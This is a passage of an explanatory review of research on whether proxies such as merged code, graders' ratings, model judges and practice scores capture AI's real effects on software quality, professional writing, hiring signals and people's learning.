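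The second group of developers took about as long whether or not the original author had used AI, and the quality of their code didn't differ significantly. Any advantage or disadvantage was too small for the experiment to detect. The original authors who used AI had taken a median of 31% less time, but they hadn't been assigned to use it at random, so some of that difference may be due to which developers preferred to work with AI.

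Both studies could be right. Borg and colleagues had everyone build the same feature, so they tested whether AI makes a given piece of software harder to change. The Cursor projects could also grow faster, and a larger project takes more work to maintain even if each part is no worse than before. The experiment by Borg and colleagues involved only one handover in a fairly small program, while complexity can build up over months. Its participants worked in late 2024, mostly before coding agents, and it didn't test how well the original authors understood their own code.

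### What happened to merged code

Some larger studies in 2026 followed AI code after it entered real projects. *Do These Violent Delights Have Violent Ends?* (Xia and Miller, 2026) tracked individual lines in 182 open-source projects from May 2025 to May 2026. For each line, it recorded whether someone later changed or deleted it, and whether that change was a bug fix, a new feature or something else.

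| Later change to a line | Rate for agents' code compared with people's | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Any change | 11% higher | 15% lower to 45% higher |
| Bug fix | 51% higher | 6% to 116% higher |
| Revert (undoing the earlier change) | 42% higher | 43% lower to 254% higher |

Lines written by agents were not clearly more likely to change than lines written by people, but the changes were more often bug fixes. Within 180 days, bug fixes had altered 4.0% of agents' lines and 2.7% of people's. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues found a difference of similar size when they checked whether merged pull requests needed repair within a month. Agents' changes also triggered 14% more security warnings per line than people's, and 51% more high-severity warnings.

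The difference varied widely between projects. When the share of pull requests a project merged without review was 10 percentage points higher, the rate of later changes to its agents' code, relative to human code, was about 6% higher. This fits the idea that review catches bad code, but projects that skip reviews may also be careless in other ways.

Xia and Miller identified agents' work by the names and signatures that tools leave in commits, so some of the "human" code probably involved AI too. This would tend to hide a real difference. They also relied largely on the commit message to sort changes into bug fixes and other types, which may bias the result in the other direction. Agents made nearly half of the bug fixes to agents' code, and if they use the word "fix" more freely than people do, the gap would look larger than it is.

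In *Debt Behind the AI Boom*, Liu, Widyasari and colleagues (2026) ran static analysis on the code before and after each of 302,600 AI-written commits in 6,299 projects. They found that 9% of the commits introduced at least one problem. Nearly 90% of the problems were code smells, which are signs of awkward design such as unused variables or error handling that hides every error. Others were bugs. In an Intel project, Copilot replaced a number with a named constant but never defined it, and the test script kept crashing until a maintainer fixed it three weeks later.

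About 23% of the problems that AI commits introduced were still in the latest version of the project. AI commits fixed slightly more code smells than they introduced, but they introduced about 1.5 times as many security problems as they fixed. The figures cover only AI commits, so they can't show whether human developers would have done better.

### What reverts, churn and warnings miss

The measures in these repository studies are closer to the outcome than merge counts are, but they are still proxies. A revert happens only if someone notices a fault and decides to undo the whole change. Developers often add a small repair instead, and undiscovered security holes don't lead to reverts. Reverts are also rare, which is why Xia and Miller's interval for them is so wide. Bugs could therefore have increased considerably at the company that doubled its pull requests, even though its revert rate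 stayed flat.

Code churn, the share of code that developers change or delete soon after writing it, includes changes that have nothing to do with defects. Developers rewrite code when it is broken, but also when customers like a feature and want more of it. By the end of Xia and Miller's study, 24% of agents' lines had been changed or deleted, compared with 34% of people's. The agents' code looks better by churn, although it needed more bug fixes. Some of the difference in churn arises because agents' lines were newer on average and had had less time to change. Code can also stay unchanged because nobody uses it or because developers are afraid to change it.

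Static analysis can check thousands of projects with little effort, and it finds problems before they do any harm. However, when Liu and colleagues inspected a sample of warnings by hand, about one in seven was a false alarm. Many serious faults also produce no warning. A tool can recognize a risky function, but it usually can't detect that the code lets one customer see another's invoice. Sandoval and colleagues gave up on static analysis for their security comparison because it raised too many false alarms and missed too many faults. They spent 66 person-hours reading the students' code instead.

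Total warnings also grow with the size of a project, while warnings per line can fall if an agent writes long-winded but harmless code. Cynthia, Muttakin and Roy (2026) used static analysis in *Beyond Bug Fixes* to show that a successful merge doesn't reliably indicate good code. This is good evidence against relying on merges, but a project with few warnings may still be insecure or hard to change. He and colleagues raise a similar doubt about complexity scores, which were designed for code that people write and read. If agents eventually do most of the maintenance, code that people find hard to follow may be easier to change than its score suggests.

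## Does better-rated writing mean better work?

Researchers who want to know whether AI improves professional writing usually ask someone to read and grade it, because they can't run tests on a press release as they could on code.

### What graders can and can't see

Most studies use human graders who don't know who wrote a text or whether the writer had access to AI. This stops them from favoring or penalizing AI use on principle, although they may guess which writers had it. Some graders give a single overall mark, while others follow a rubric that lists the criteria and describes what earns each mark.

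Readability formulas do without readers altogether. The Flesch Reading Ease score, for instance, is

206.8 − 1.015 × (words per sentence) − 84.6 × (syllables per word)

A text with 20 words per sentence and 1.5 syllables per word scores about 60, and one with 30 words and 1.8 syllables scores about 24, which means it is much harder to read. Two people who apply the formula will always get the same number, but the formula doesn't measure meaning, so "The drug works" and "The drug fails" have identical scores.

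A language model can also apply a rubric, and it can grade far more texts than a team of people could read.

Suppose a memo recommends closing a shop because its sales fell by 12%. A grader who sees only the memo can tell whether it is clear and whether the conclusion follows. The grader can't tell that the shop was shut for two months for building work, which only the accounts show. The grader also can't know whether the writer could defend the memo in a meeting, or what the chief executive will do after reading it. An expert may catch a false statement that a student would miss, but only if the expert happens to know the fact.

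### The experiment that others copied

In *Experimental Evidence on the Productivity Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence*, Noy and Zhang describe an experiment from early 2023 that became a model for later studies. They gave 453 college-educated professionals, including marketers, grant writers and managers, two writing tasks of 20 to 30 minutes each, such as a press release or a delicate email. Between the tasks, a randomly chosen half signed up for ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-3.5, and could use it for the second task. The other half signed up for an unrelated text editor, so that both groups made a similar effort. Participants in both groups earned more if their writing received better grades.

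Three people from the writer's occupation graded each text from 1 to 7 without knowing which group it came from. With ChatGPT, the average time fell from 27 minutes to 17 and the average grade rose from 3.8 to 4.5. Noy and Zhang report these changes as 40% less time and 18% higher quality. The quality percentage is harder to interpret than the time percentage because the grading scale starts at 1, not 0. Measured in points above 1, the same gain is 26%.

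Graders often disagreed, and any two grades for the same text had an average correlation of only 0.44. Averaging several graders helps. If their errors are independent and each pair correlates at r, the reliability of an average over k graders is

kr ÷ (1 + (k − 1)r)

The average of three graders' scores has a reliability of 0.70, meaning that a second panel of three would give averages that correlate with the first panel's at about 0.70. But averaging doesn't remove errors that the graders share, such as overrating texts with fluent openings. Their pay may have encouraged shared errors, because part of it depended on how closely their grades matched those of others who read the same texts. This discourages careless grading, but it also rewards graders for marking what everyone will notice and ignoring a subtle flaw that only one of them will catch.

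A third of the ChatGPT group said they had submitted its first answer unedited. Those who edited were active for only about three minutes on average after pasting in the text. Longer editing didn't bring higher grades, and the edited texts scored no better than raw ChatGPT output. Most of the edits were superficial, so perhaps they added nothing. But if someone had corrected a wrong date, graders who didn't know the right one would hardly have rewarded the correction.

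There was little to correct anyway. Noy and Zhang point out that the tasks called for clear, persuasive and fairly generic writing, and didn't require precise facts or knowledge of a particular company. Checking the facts in open-ended research tasks would have exceeded their budget for graders. They also didn't send the texts to real readers, so the experiment didn't test whether a press release with a higher grade would have interested more journalists.

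Two months after the experiment, 42% of the ChatGPT group had used it at work in the past week, compared with 27% of the other writers, which suggests that many people found it useful outside the experiment. In an earlier follow-up, about a third of those who weren't using it said it was no use in their job, mostly because it lacked the specific knowledge of customers and products that their writing depended on. The graded tasks did not require this knowledge.

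### A task chosen because GPT-4 would fail

*Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues, 2026) reports a 2023 experiment that tested 758 Boston Consulting Group consultants on tasks that GPT-4 handled well and one that it didn't. The researchers randomly assigned each consultant to work alone, with GPT-4, or with GPT-4 and a short lesson in prompting.

About half of the consultants developed an idea for a new shoe in 18 steps, from brainstorming to writing a press release. GPT-4 was good at this task. Human graders gave an average mark of 4.4 out of 10 to work done without AI, 5.7 to work done with GPT-4, and 5.9 to work done with both GPT-4 and the lesson.

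The other half had to advise a chief executive on which of the company's brands had the most potential for growth. They had a spreadsheet that seemed complete and interviews with details that changed the answer. The researchers designed the task so that GPT-4 would reach the wrong conclusion if a consultant simply pasted everything in. Only one brand was right, so they could measure correctness separately from writing quality. Other consultants and business students rated how clear, persuasive and coherent each recommendation was, without knowing which brand was correct.

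| | No AI | GPT-4 | GPT-4 and lesson |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct recommendations | 84% | 71% | 60% |
| Rated coherence (1 to 10) | 5.9 | 6.9 | 7.3 |
| Average time | 38 minutes | 31 minutes | 26 minutes |

Consultants who used GPT-4 worked faster and got higher ratings than those who worked without it, but they gave the wrong advice more often. A lesson in using GPT-4 appears to have widened this gap in accuracy, though the difference between the GPT-4 users who had the lesson and those who didn't could be due to chance.

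The ratings were weakly related to correctness. Among consultants without AI, correct recommendations averaged 6.0 and incorrect ones 5.3. But AI raised the rating of an incorrect recommendation by roughly 1.4 to 1.8 points, after adjusting for differences between the consultants. A typical incorrect recommendation written with AI therefore scored about 7, a point higher than a correct one written without it. Only about 20 of the consultants without AI were wrong, so these averages are rough.

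A recommendation is coherent if its sentences support one another, and correct if it fits the evidence. Coherence and correctness tend to go together when a consultant works alone, because the consultant probably has to study the spreadsheet and the interviews to find enough to say. With GPT-4, a consultant could produce a coherent case for the wrong brand without reading the interviews closely.

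The researchers chose this single task because GPT-4 failed at it, and today's much stronger models might well get it right. We therefore can't infer from the drop in correctness how often AI misleads consultants now. The problem with the ratings is less dated, because it will arise whenever a model writes a wrong answer well and graders don't have the right one.

Dell'Acqua and colleagues also checked whether AI text had misled the graders of the shoe tasks. Specialists in shoe design regraded the answers and found slightly larger gains, of 36% and 39%, which the researchers consider strong evidence against systematic bias. The regrading does show that the result doesn't depend on the tastes of business students. But the specialists also saw only the text, so they could judge no better than the students whether anyone would buy the shoe.

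In another check, designers rated the individual shoe ideas for creativity and ignored spelling and grammar. AI improved these ratings by 12% and 14%, compared with 30% and 34% in the main analysis. The creativity ratings cover just the first of the 18 questions, so the comparison isn't exact. Still, part of the larger gain may have come from how well people presented their ideas.

### When a model does the grading

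GPT-4 also graded the shoe answers. By its grades, AI improved quality by 17% to 19%, a little over half the improvement by human grades. The gains in points are much closer, at 1.2 to 1.3 by GPT-4's grades and 1.3 to 1.5 by human grades. GPT-4 gave everyone higher grades. The consultants without AI averaged 7.1 from GPT-4 and 4.4 from people, so a similar gain in points is a smaller percentage of GPT-4's average.

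Researchers often justify a model judge by showing that it agrees with people, but that isn't enough if the model and the people share a bias. Model judges tend to give longer answers higher scores, and tidy headings, bullet points or a confident tone can also raise their scores without adding content. Human graders have similar biases, but these differ from person to person and partly cancel out. A single model applies the same bias to every text, so grading more texts doesn't reduce the error. This error matters even more if developers then train a model on the ratings.

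Some precautions are simple. A judge that compares two answers may favor whichever comes first, so researchers can show each pair in both orders. Length needs a statistical correction. Suppose a judge prefers assistant A to assistant B 60% of the time, and A's answers are usually twice as long. A researcher can fit this equation to many comparisons:

log(odds that the judge prefers A) = a + b × log₂(length of A's answer ÷ length of B's)

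Here b is the advantage an answer gets from being twice as long, and a is the advantage A keeps when the lengths are equal. A 60% preference for A means odds of 1.5 to 1, whose logarithm is 0.405. If b is 0.3, then a is 0.105, and A would win only about 53% of comparisons at equal length. AlpacaEval, an automatic benchmark for chatbots, uses a similar correction.

The correction can remove some of A's real merit along with the padding if A's answers are longer because they include a warning that B left out. It also works only for features included in the equation. A researcher can add the number of headings or bullet points, but unearned confidence is harder to count. No correction for style would have helped with the consultants' task, because two recommendations could have the same length and format but name different brands.

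A judge needs the relevant evidence to detect that kind of error. Researchers can give the judge the correct answer or the source documents, or ask narrower questions it can answer from the text alone. For example, they can ask whether a job application mentions the skills in the advertisement, rather than whether the application is good.

### When polish was hard to fake

Readers have long treated good writing as evidence about the writer. In Noy and Zhang's experiment, people without ChatGPT who did well on the first text tended to do well on the second, with a correlation of 0.41 between the two grades. With ChatGPT it was 0.14. The second text had become better on average but said much less about who could write well unaided. (Whether people learn anything while producing a better text is a separate question.)

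The economist Michael Spence explained in 1973 how an action can be informative simply because it's costly. Suppose a tailored job application costs a strong programmer $2 worth of time and a weak one $10, and looking like a strong candidate is worth $5 to either. Only strong programmers will write one, so employers can treat a tailored application as a sign of a strong programmer even if they don't care about the prose. If AI cuts the cost to a few cents for everyone, weak programmers will send tailored applications too, and employers can no longer use them to tell strong programmers from weak ones.

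Galdin and Silbert (2025), in *Making Talk Cheap*, tested this on Freelancer.com, a website where employers hire people for short jobs. They studied about 61,000 coding jobs and 2.7 million applications from January 2021 to July 2024. Each application consists of a price and a short written proposal. ChatGPT was released in November 2022, and the site added its own tool for writing proposals in April 2023.

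A language model scored proposals from 0 to 18 on nine narrow questions, such as whether the worker had evidently read the job details. Questions about tailoring counted double, and a proposal nearly identical to another by the same worker scored zero on them. On a small sample, the model's scores matched a person's at least as closely as two people's scores matched each other.

| | Before ChatGPT | From late March 2024 |
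|---|---|---|
| Average score | 5.2 | 7.5 (11.9 with the site's AI tool) |
| Price cut that helps as much as a one-standard-deviation better score | $25.67 | $14.85 |
| Change in the chance of a five-star job per extra point | 1.7 percentage points | None detectable |
| When the same worker spends longer on a proposal | Higher score | Lower score with the site's AI tool |

A five-star job is one that the worker completes and the employer gives the top rating, so this measures the work itself. Before ChatGPT, the chance of a five-star job was about five percentage points higher when the proposal scored three points higher. By 2024 that link had disappeared. The later period had fewer hires, but enough to rule out a link as strong as the earlier one. Time spent on the application predicted good work about as well as before, but employers can't see how long someone spent, and they can no longer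 infer it from the proposal.

A better proposal no longer predicted a better result in 2024, but employers still paid something for one, perhaps because they hadn't fully adjusted. The $14.85 figure understates how far their response had fallen, because scores had become more spread out. The effect of each point on hiring fell by almost two thirds.

Other things changed between the two periods. The average number of applications per job rose from 29 to 63, and AI may have changed what employers outsourced. But the timing supports Galdin and Silbert's explanation. Scores for the same workers were steady until April 2023 and then rose sharply, and employers responded less to scores after each of the two tools appeared. Galdin and Silbert acknowledge that Wiles, Munyikwa and Horton found evidence against the signaling theory in a similar setting.

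Galdin and Silbert also simulated a market in which proposals reveal nothing. Employers hired the ablest fifth of workers 19% less often and the least able fifth 14% more often, partly because they had little other information about ability. The researchers estimate that visible characteristics, such as a worker's reputation on the site, explain only about 3% of the differences in ability. The simulation uses a model of the market before ChatGPT, so it doesn't measure what has happened since.

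### Complex prose in scientific papers

Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*, found that an old sign of merit had reversed. They analyzed 2.1 million preprints (papers posted before formal publication) from January 2018 to June 2024, and used a detector to look for word patterns typical of AI in the abstracts. After authors started using AI, their output rose by 36% to 60%, depending on the archive, compared with similar authors who hadn't started.

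The researchers measured the complexity of the writing with an inverted Flesch score, so that longer sentences and words score higher. They used publication in a journal or conference by June 2024 as a proxy for quality. More complex writing went with a higher chance of publication among papers without signs of AI, but a lower chance among papers with them. The pattern was the same in all three archives, and also when the researchers used reviewers' scores for all 7,243 submissions to a leading machine-learning conference. They found the same reversal for promotional language.

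The study by Kusumegi and colleagues can't establish their conclusion that complex AI prose often disguises weak research, though it is plausible. AI-assisted papers were more complex on average, so among them a high complexity score may partly reflect how much of the text a model wrote. Authors who leave most of the writing to AI may also be more likely to rush the research. Reviewers may also mark down papers that sound like ChatGPT, whatever their merits, which would produce the same reversal. The study ran its AI detector only on abstracts, and the detector misses authors who edit AI text heavily.

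Whichever explanation is right, complexity is now a bad way to compare papers. An editor who still gives polished, intricate prose the benefit of the doubt would favor the AI-assisted papers that are less likely to succeed. Kusumegi and colleagues worry that editors will rely more on an author's reputation or university. This would hurt some of the people AI helps most, since output increased most among researchers with Asian names, many of whom probably write in a second language.

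### What readers do with the extra text

What readers choose to buy is a later measure of a book than a grade. Reimers and Waldfogel (2026), in *AI and the Quantity and Usage of Creative Products*, studied e-books on Amazon, where monthly releases rose from about 100,000 in 2020–2022 to over 300,000 by late 2025. They measured a book's use mainly by how many readers had rated it, adjusted for how long it had been on sale.

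Average use fell, and books containing AI text, which made up more than half of the releases in 2025, account for the decline. But the number of modestly used books rose. Both can happen when releases grow fast enough. For example, if the share of books that find a modest audience halves from 10% to 5% while releases triple from 100,000 to 300,000, the number of such books rises from 10,000 to 15,000. Books seem to have done somewhat better than the phone apps that Demirer and colleagues studied, where releases surged but total use stayed flat.

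*How Large Language Models Are Reshaping the Book Market* (2026), the National Bureau of Economic Research's summary of an earlier version of the paper, reports that the 200th-best new book in a category and month was better than before, but the top 100 were not. It estimates that the drop in average quality would have reduced consumer surplus, the value readers get from books beyond what they pay, by 13% if the number of books had stayed the same. Because more books were released, consumer surplus instead rose by about 5%.

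Such estimates depend heavily on the economic model. In the first version of their paper, Reimers and Waldfogel thought that AI could eventually raise the surplus by a quarter to a half, and they now say that AI books have raised it "only modestly". They also changed "Quality" in the title to "Usage", which fits the data better because a book can lose readers just because it has three times as many competitors.

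AI books have fewer readers mostly because of who uses AI, so their low readership doesn't show that AI made them worse. Authors whose books would have found few readers anyway are more likely to use it. Authors who were already publishing before AI now release more books, including at least as many without AI text as before.

A bad document from a colleague is harder to ignore than a bad book. Researchers at Stanford and the coaching company BetterUp use "workslop" to mean AI-generated work that "masquerades as good work" but lacks the substance to advance a task (quoted in MacLellan, 2025). They surveyed 1,150 American desk workers in September 2025. According to BetterUp's *The hidden cost of workslop*, 40% had received workslop in the past month, and 53% admitted sending it at least sometimes.

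Respondents said they spent nearly two hours dealing with each case. BetterUp uses their answers to calculate a cost of $186 a month per affected employee, or about $9 million a year for a company of 10,000 people (10,000 × 40% × $186 × 12). But BetterUp also reports that this was only about 20 minutes longer than they would have spent if the sender had done the work without AI. If only those 20 minutes count as the loss, the $9 million falls to about $1.6 million. Even that figure leaves out the sender's time, including any that AI saved.

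The survey also relies on people's memories of how long they spent and their guesses about which documents came from AI. Someone may not suspect that AI wrote an excellent report, but may blame it for a muddled one that a careless colleague wrote. BetterUp, which sells coaching, has some interest in the problem looking large. The answers are decent evidence that many people find such documents a nuisance, but not of how much time the documents take up. A company could measure that by recording how long recipients spend on a random sample of documents written with and without AI, including the good ones.

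## Does a better result with AI mean that the person has learned?

In Noy and Zhang's experiment, professionals wrote better texts with ChatGPT, but nobody tested whether they had become better writers. An employer who only needs a press release may not care, but a teacher or an employer training a recruit does, because they want the person to be more capable afterwards.

### Performance and learning

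Psychologists distinguish performance, which is what people achieve during practice, from learning, which is a change that persists after a delay and under different conditions. Fan (2026), in *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation*, takes this distinction from Soderstrom and Bjork (2015) and stresses that either can improve without the other. A pupil who does twenty long divisions in a row may get the last ten right and be unable to do one a week later, while another may make mistakes all afternoon and remember the method for years. Practice that feels harder, for instance because the learner has to recall a method instead of looking it up, often produces more durable learning. AI that removes this difficulty may therefore also reduce learning.

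Fan writes Y for the immediate output, such as an essay or a program, and K for what the person can do without AI. If K₀ is this ability before a period of AI use and K₁ is the ability afterwards, the change is

ΔK = K₁ − K₀

A person's knowledge after working with AI (K₁) should include what they retain and can transfer to new tasks, so a quiz five minutes later measures only part of it. Anyone who judges learning by the quality of AI-assisted work (Y) is using that quality as a proxy for the change in the person's knowledge (ΔK).

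In a randomized trial, K₀ should be about the same in both groups, so researchers often test people only at the end. A lower score in the AI group usually means that its members learned less than the others, not necessarily that they lost an ability they had before.

### Better practice, worse exams

In *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024) measured both performance during practice and later ability in nearly 1,000 high school students. The trial consisted of four 90-minute mathematics sessions in about fifty classrooms in Turkey, according to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*. Some students practiced without AI. Others used "GPT Base", which worked like ordinary ChatGPT, or "GPT Tutor", which ran on the same model but was instructed to give hints instead of solutions. All students then took an exam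 without AI.

| Compared with students without AI | Practice grades | Exam grades |
|---|---|---|
| GPT Base | 48% higher | 17% lower |
| GPT Tutor | 127% higher | No detectable difference |

A school that looked only at practice grades would have concluded that both tools helped. Discounting the grades wouldn't have fixed the mistake, because gains in practice had no consistent relationship to changes in learning. A 48% rise in practice grades went with a loss in learning, while a rise more than twice as large went with no detectable change.

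Bastani and colleagues think that students with GPT Base used it as a "crutch". The GPT Tutor result is encouraging for designers of such tools, since changing the instructions seems to have prevented most of the harm. But students with GPT Tutor did no better on the exam than classmates who had practiced without AI, so their excellent practice grades were misleading too.

In a trial of 117 students by Fan Yizhou and colleagues (2025), ChatGPT raised essay scores, but the researchers detected no difference in how much knowledge the students gained or how well they applied it elsewhere. With so few students, the trial could easily have missed a small gain or loss in knowledge. Students with ChatGPT also checked their own work less, which the researchers call "metacognitive laziness".

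Bergh and Vassar (2026), in *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT*, gave 59 computer science students three short C programming tasks in a laboratory. About half could use ChatGPT, and the rest could use Google with its AI features switched off. Automated tests graded the code. The students then answered ten questions about the tasks without seeing their code, and answered the same questions again 48 hours later.

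| | ChatGPT | Web search |
|---|---|---|
| Coding score | 89% | 69% |
| Quiz score immediately afterwards | 41% | 53% |
| Quiz score after 48 hours | 39% | 52% |
| Unable to recall any line of their code after 48 hours | 41% | 4% |
| Average time on the tasks | 16 minutes | 24 minutes |

The gap in quiz scores was already there when the session ended, and the two groups then forgot at about the same rate. So the students with ChatGPT seem to have learned less during the session.

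It is less clear how much this shows about programming skill. Some questions covered general concepts, but others asked about details of the student's own solution, which students will remember better if they wrote it themselves. Nobody had to write a new program without AI. The ChatGPT group also finished about eight minutes sooner, and might have caught up if they had spent that time on more exercises. Bergh and Vassar cite an earlier experiment in which AI raised beginners' scores in Python without significantly changing what they retained, either immediately or a week later.

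### Programmers learning a new library

In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) recruited 52 Python users who had never worked with Trio, a library for programs that do several things at once. A randomly chosen half had a chat assistant that could write the complete solution on request. Everyone had up to 35 minutes for two tasks, then took a quiz without AI on Trio's concepts, reading code and finding bugs. The researchers left out questions on writing code because people can easily look up syntax but need to read and debug code to check what an AI has written.

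The average quiz score was 50% with AI and 67% without, according to Anthropic, where Tamkin works. The paper also gives the gap as 4.15 points out of 27, or about 15 percentage points rather than 17. AI didn't significantly reduce the average time spent on the tasks, although everyone who had it finished both and four of the 26 people without it did not. The gap in scores was largest on the debugging questions. People without AI had run into more errors during the tasks and had to fix them on their own, which was probably good practice.

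The participants seem to have had some idea of this, since those with AI found the tasks easier but reported learning less. METR's developers, by contrast, were wrong even about whether AI had saved them time.

Tom Smykowski, a critic quoted by InfoQ (2026), objects that the experiment tested how people learn something new to them and that we can conclude little from it about programmers in general. He is right about the scope, but experienced programmers constantly have to learn new libraries, and more than half of the participants had been coding for at least seven years. People without AI scored higher on average at every level of experience. A more serious limitation is that the quiz came straight after the tasks, so it didn't measure retention. The researchers also told everyone to work as fast as possible, which may have encouraged people to paste in answers.

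The size of the effect is uncertain too. With 26 people in each group, a gap has to reach about 0.56 standard deviations to be statistically significant. If the true effect is smaller, a trial of this size will either miss it or overestimate it. The researchers measured a gap of 0.74 standard deviations in this trial and 1.7 in an earlier pilot with 20 people.

Unassisted performance is hard to measure. In the first pilot, 35% of the people who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway, and about a quarter still did after explicit warnings. Shen and Tamkin eventually moved to another recruitment platform, where they could check screen recordings.

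### Giving up sooner

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three online trials with 1,222 people in total. Participants worked through fraction problems or reading questions, and a randomly chosen group had a GPT-5 assistant. The assistant already had the solution to each fraction problem, so a participant could type "answer?" and copy the reply. The researchers then removed the assistant without warning and gave everyone three more problems. Participants could skip any problem, and their pay didn't depend on how many they got right.

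| Last three problems, all without AI | Correct: AI group | Correct: control group | Skipped: AI group | Skipped: control group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions, first trial | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, second trial | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Reading | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The first trial exaggerates the effect. The researchers dropped anyone who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, to remove people who couldn't do fractions. But people in the AI group could pass this check by copying answers. It removed 43 people from the control group and at most six from the AI group, so more of the weak participants stayed in the AI group. In the second trial, the researchers instead screened everyone with a short test before the AI appeared. The gap in correct answers fell from 17 percentage points to 6 but was still statistically significant, while the difference in skipping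 was not statistically significant.

Liu and colleagues interpret skipping as a lack of persistence, and suggest that people who get answers in seconds start to find ordinary effort too much. In all three trials, the rise in skipping was about half as large as the fall in correct answers. So even if the AI group would have solved every extra problem they skipped, unwillingness to try could explain only about half of that fall.

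A test without AI is also a proxy for ability, and this one partly measured mood. Most adults learned fractions long ago, and 15 minutes with an assistant is unlikely to have erased that knowledge. People may have been annoyed at losing the tool. In the second trial, the researchers gave the control group a panel of worked examples and took that away too, but few people would miss it as much as an assistant that could answer every question. Nobody knows whether the effect lasted until the next day. The participants were also unsupervised, and the researchers had only asked them not to use other help. If some of the control group used a chatbot in another window throughout, the true gap was smaller.

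### When people learned more with AI

Contractor and Reyes (2026) found the opposite of Bastani and colleagues' main result. In their trial of 211 students, which Fan describes, access to an assistant raised scores on a later supervised test without AI by 0.27 standard deviations. If scores follow a bell curve, that would move an average student from the 50th percentile to about the 61st. Most of the gain remained a week later, so the trial is better evidence about retention than the quizzes researchers gave on the same day.

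Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2025) studied customer support workers who had an AI assistant that sometimes broke down. During these outages, workers who had used the assistant still handled chats faster than before they had it (recounted in Yao, 2026, *When the Scaffold Stays On*). An outage is a useful test because it happens without warning during real work. Speed is only part of good support, and some of the improvement may have come from experience rather than the assistant. But if relying on AI had badly damaged these workers' skills, we would expect them to struggle when it failed. Unlike people solving a set of fraction problems, support workers keep seeing similar problems, so they can remember a good suggested reply and reuse it later without the assistant.

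In *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help*, researchers tested written help with mathematics problems on 274 people. Scores rose by 17% among those who saw ChatGPT's help and by 1.85% among those who had no help. The gain with ChatGPT's help didn't differ significantly from the gain with human tutors' help. Gregory Kestin, a Harvard physics lecturer, built an AI tutor that reveals one step at a time and encourages students to try first. He credits these design choices for its success, according to KQED's *An AI tutor helped Harvard students learn more physics in less time*.

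Different comparison groups explain some of the disagreement. A student who is stuck and has no help may learn almost nothing, so an explanation from AI is a large improvement. The control group in Bergh and Vassar's experiment could search the web, and probably learned something by doing so. Before applying these results, a company or school should consider what its own people would do without AI.

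AI can also help some people and harm others while leaving the average unchanged, so the average alone can miss its effects. Yao describes a three-month experiment by Autor and colleagues (2026) in which patent lawyers produced better drafts with AI. On a later task without AI, senior lawyers who had used it did better than the control group. Junior lawyers who had used it did no better on average, but more of them did either very well or very badly.

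### Do explanations help more than answers?

Most of these studies suggest that people learn more when they use AI to understand a problem than when they use it to get the answer. Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings and sorted the participants who had access to AI into six groups.

| How they used the assistant | People | Average time | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asked it to write everything | 4 | 19.5 minutes | 39% |
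| Began with questions, then handed over the coding | 4 | 22 minutes | 35% |
| Asked it repeatedly to fix or check code | 4 | 31 minutes | 24% |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 minutes | 65% |
| Asked for code together with explanations | 3 | 24 minutes | 68% |
| Had it write code, then asked questions about the code | 2 | 24 minutes | 86% |

People who asked the assistant only about concepts scored about as well as people without AI. Those who kept asking it to fix their code scored lowest and took longest, so they learned less without saving time.

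In the trial by Contractor and Reyes, it was also mainly the students who asked for explanations who gained. Those who had the assistant generate text lost their gains when they could no longer use it. In the second fractions trial by Liu and colleagues, people who said they mostly took direct answers later solved 65% of the problems without AI, while those who asked for hints solved 76%, about the same as the control group.

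These results don't show that anyone can protect their skills by asking for explanations. Participants chose how to use the assistant, and a curious or able person may be more likely to ask why the code works, but would probably have scored well anyway. Two people with an average of 86% are also far too few to justify recommending a method.

The fractions trial shows how strong this selection can be. Of the people with access to the assistant, 37 said they never used it. They later solved 89% of the problems, compared with 77% in the control group. Neither group had used AI, so AI can hardly explain the 12-point difference. People who choose not to use an available assistant are probably unusually confident or determined, even though their scores on the short test beforehand were not significantly different from other people's. A similar selection effect could easily account for the 11-point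 advantage of people who chose to ask for hints.

Researchers could avoid this problem by randomly assigning how people use AI, but they can't fully control that use. Fan distinguishes the condition that researchers assign, such as an interface that gives only hints, from how much of the thinking the person then does. A student can click through five hints without thinking about any of them, or get a full answer and check every line. Bastani and colleagues randomized the interface, so their trial shows that a tutor's design can affect learning, but it doesn't prove that extra thinking by students caused the effect.

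Wu, Belem and colleagues (2026), in *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, tried to influence how much people used AI by varying the point penalty for using it. Their 124 participants used logical clues to put six objects in order, first without AI, then for 20 minutes with or without it, and finally without it again. A solved puzzle earned one point, and each request for help revealed the correct place of one object and deducted either 0.1 or 0.18 points. The researchers measured performance as correctly placed objects per minute, which combines speed and accuracy.

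Between the first and last phases, this rate rose by 1.95 for people without AI, 1.66 for those with expensive AI and 1.32 for those with cheap AI. This order is consistent with easy help reducing learning, but the evidence is weak. The difference between the cheap and no-AI groups was significant only by a lenient test (one-sided, at the 10% level), and in the last phase people who had used cheap AI were slower but as accurate as the other groups.

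Wu and colleagues also checked whether performance in the middle phase predicted performance afterwards. A single formula fitted to everyone overestimated the later rate of people who had used AI by 0.22 objects per minute, about 6% of their average, and underestimated everyone else's by 0.15. So assisted performance overstated what people could do alone, though only modestly in this experiment.

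The number of requests for help did not predict how much people improved, but the share of time they spent working alone before asking did, though this result was barely statistically significant. People also chose how long to work alone, so the result may reflect determination as much as the benefit of trying first. Still, it suggests that the number of prompts, which is easy to collect, may indicate less about learning than when in the task a person asks for help.

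More effort by the learner isn't always better. Fan describes a semester-long trial by Alsaiari and colleagues (2026), who randomly assigned 329 students different kinds of AI feedback. Students who received specific directions had about three times the odds of revising their work as those who received only prompts to reflect. Beginners often didn't know what to do with these prompts. Revising isn't the same as learning either, but a student who doesn't try to improve the work is unlikely to learn much from the feedback.

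### Months and years of use

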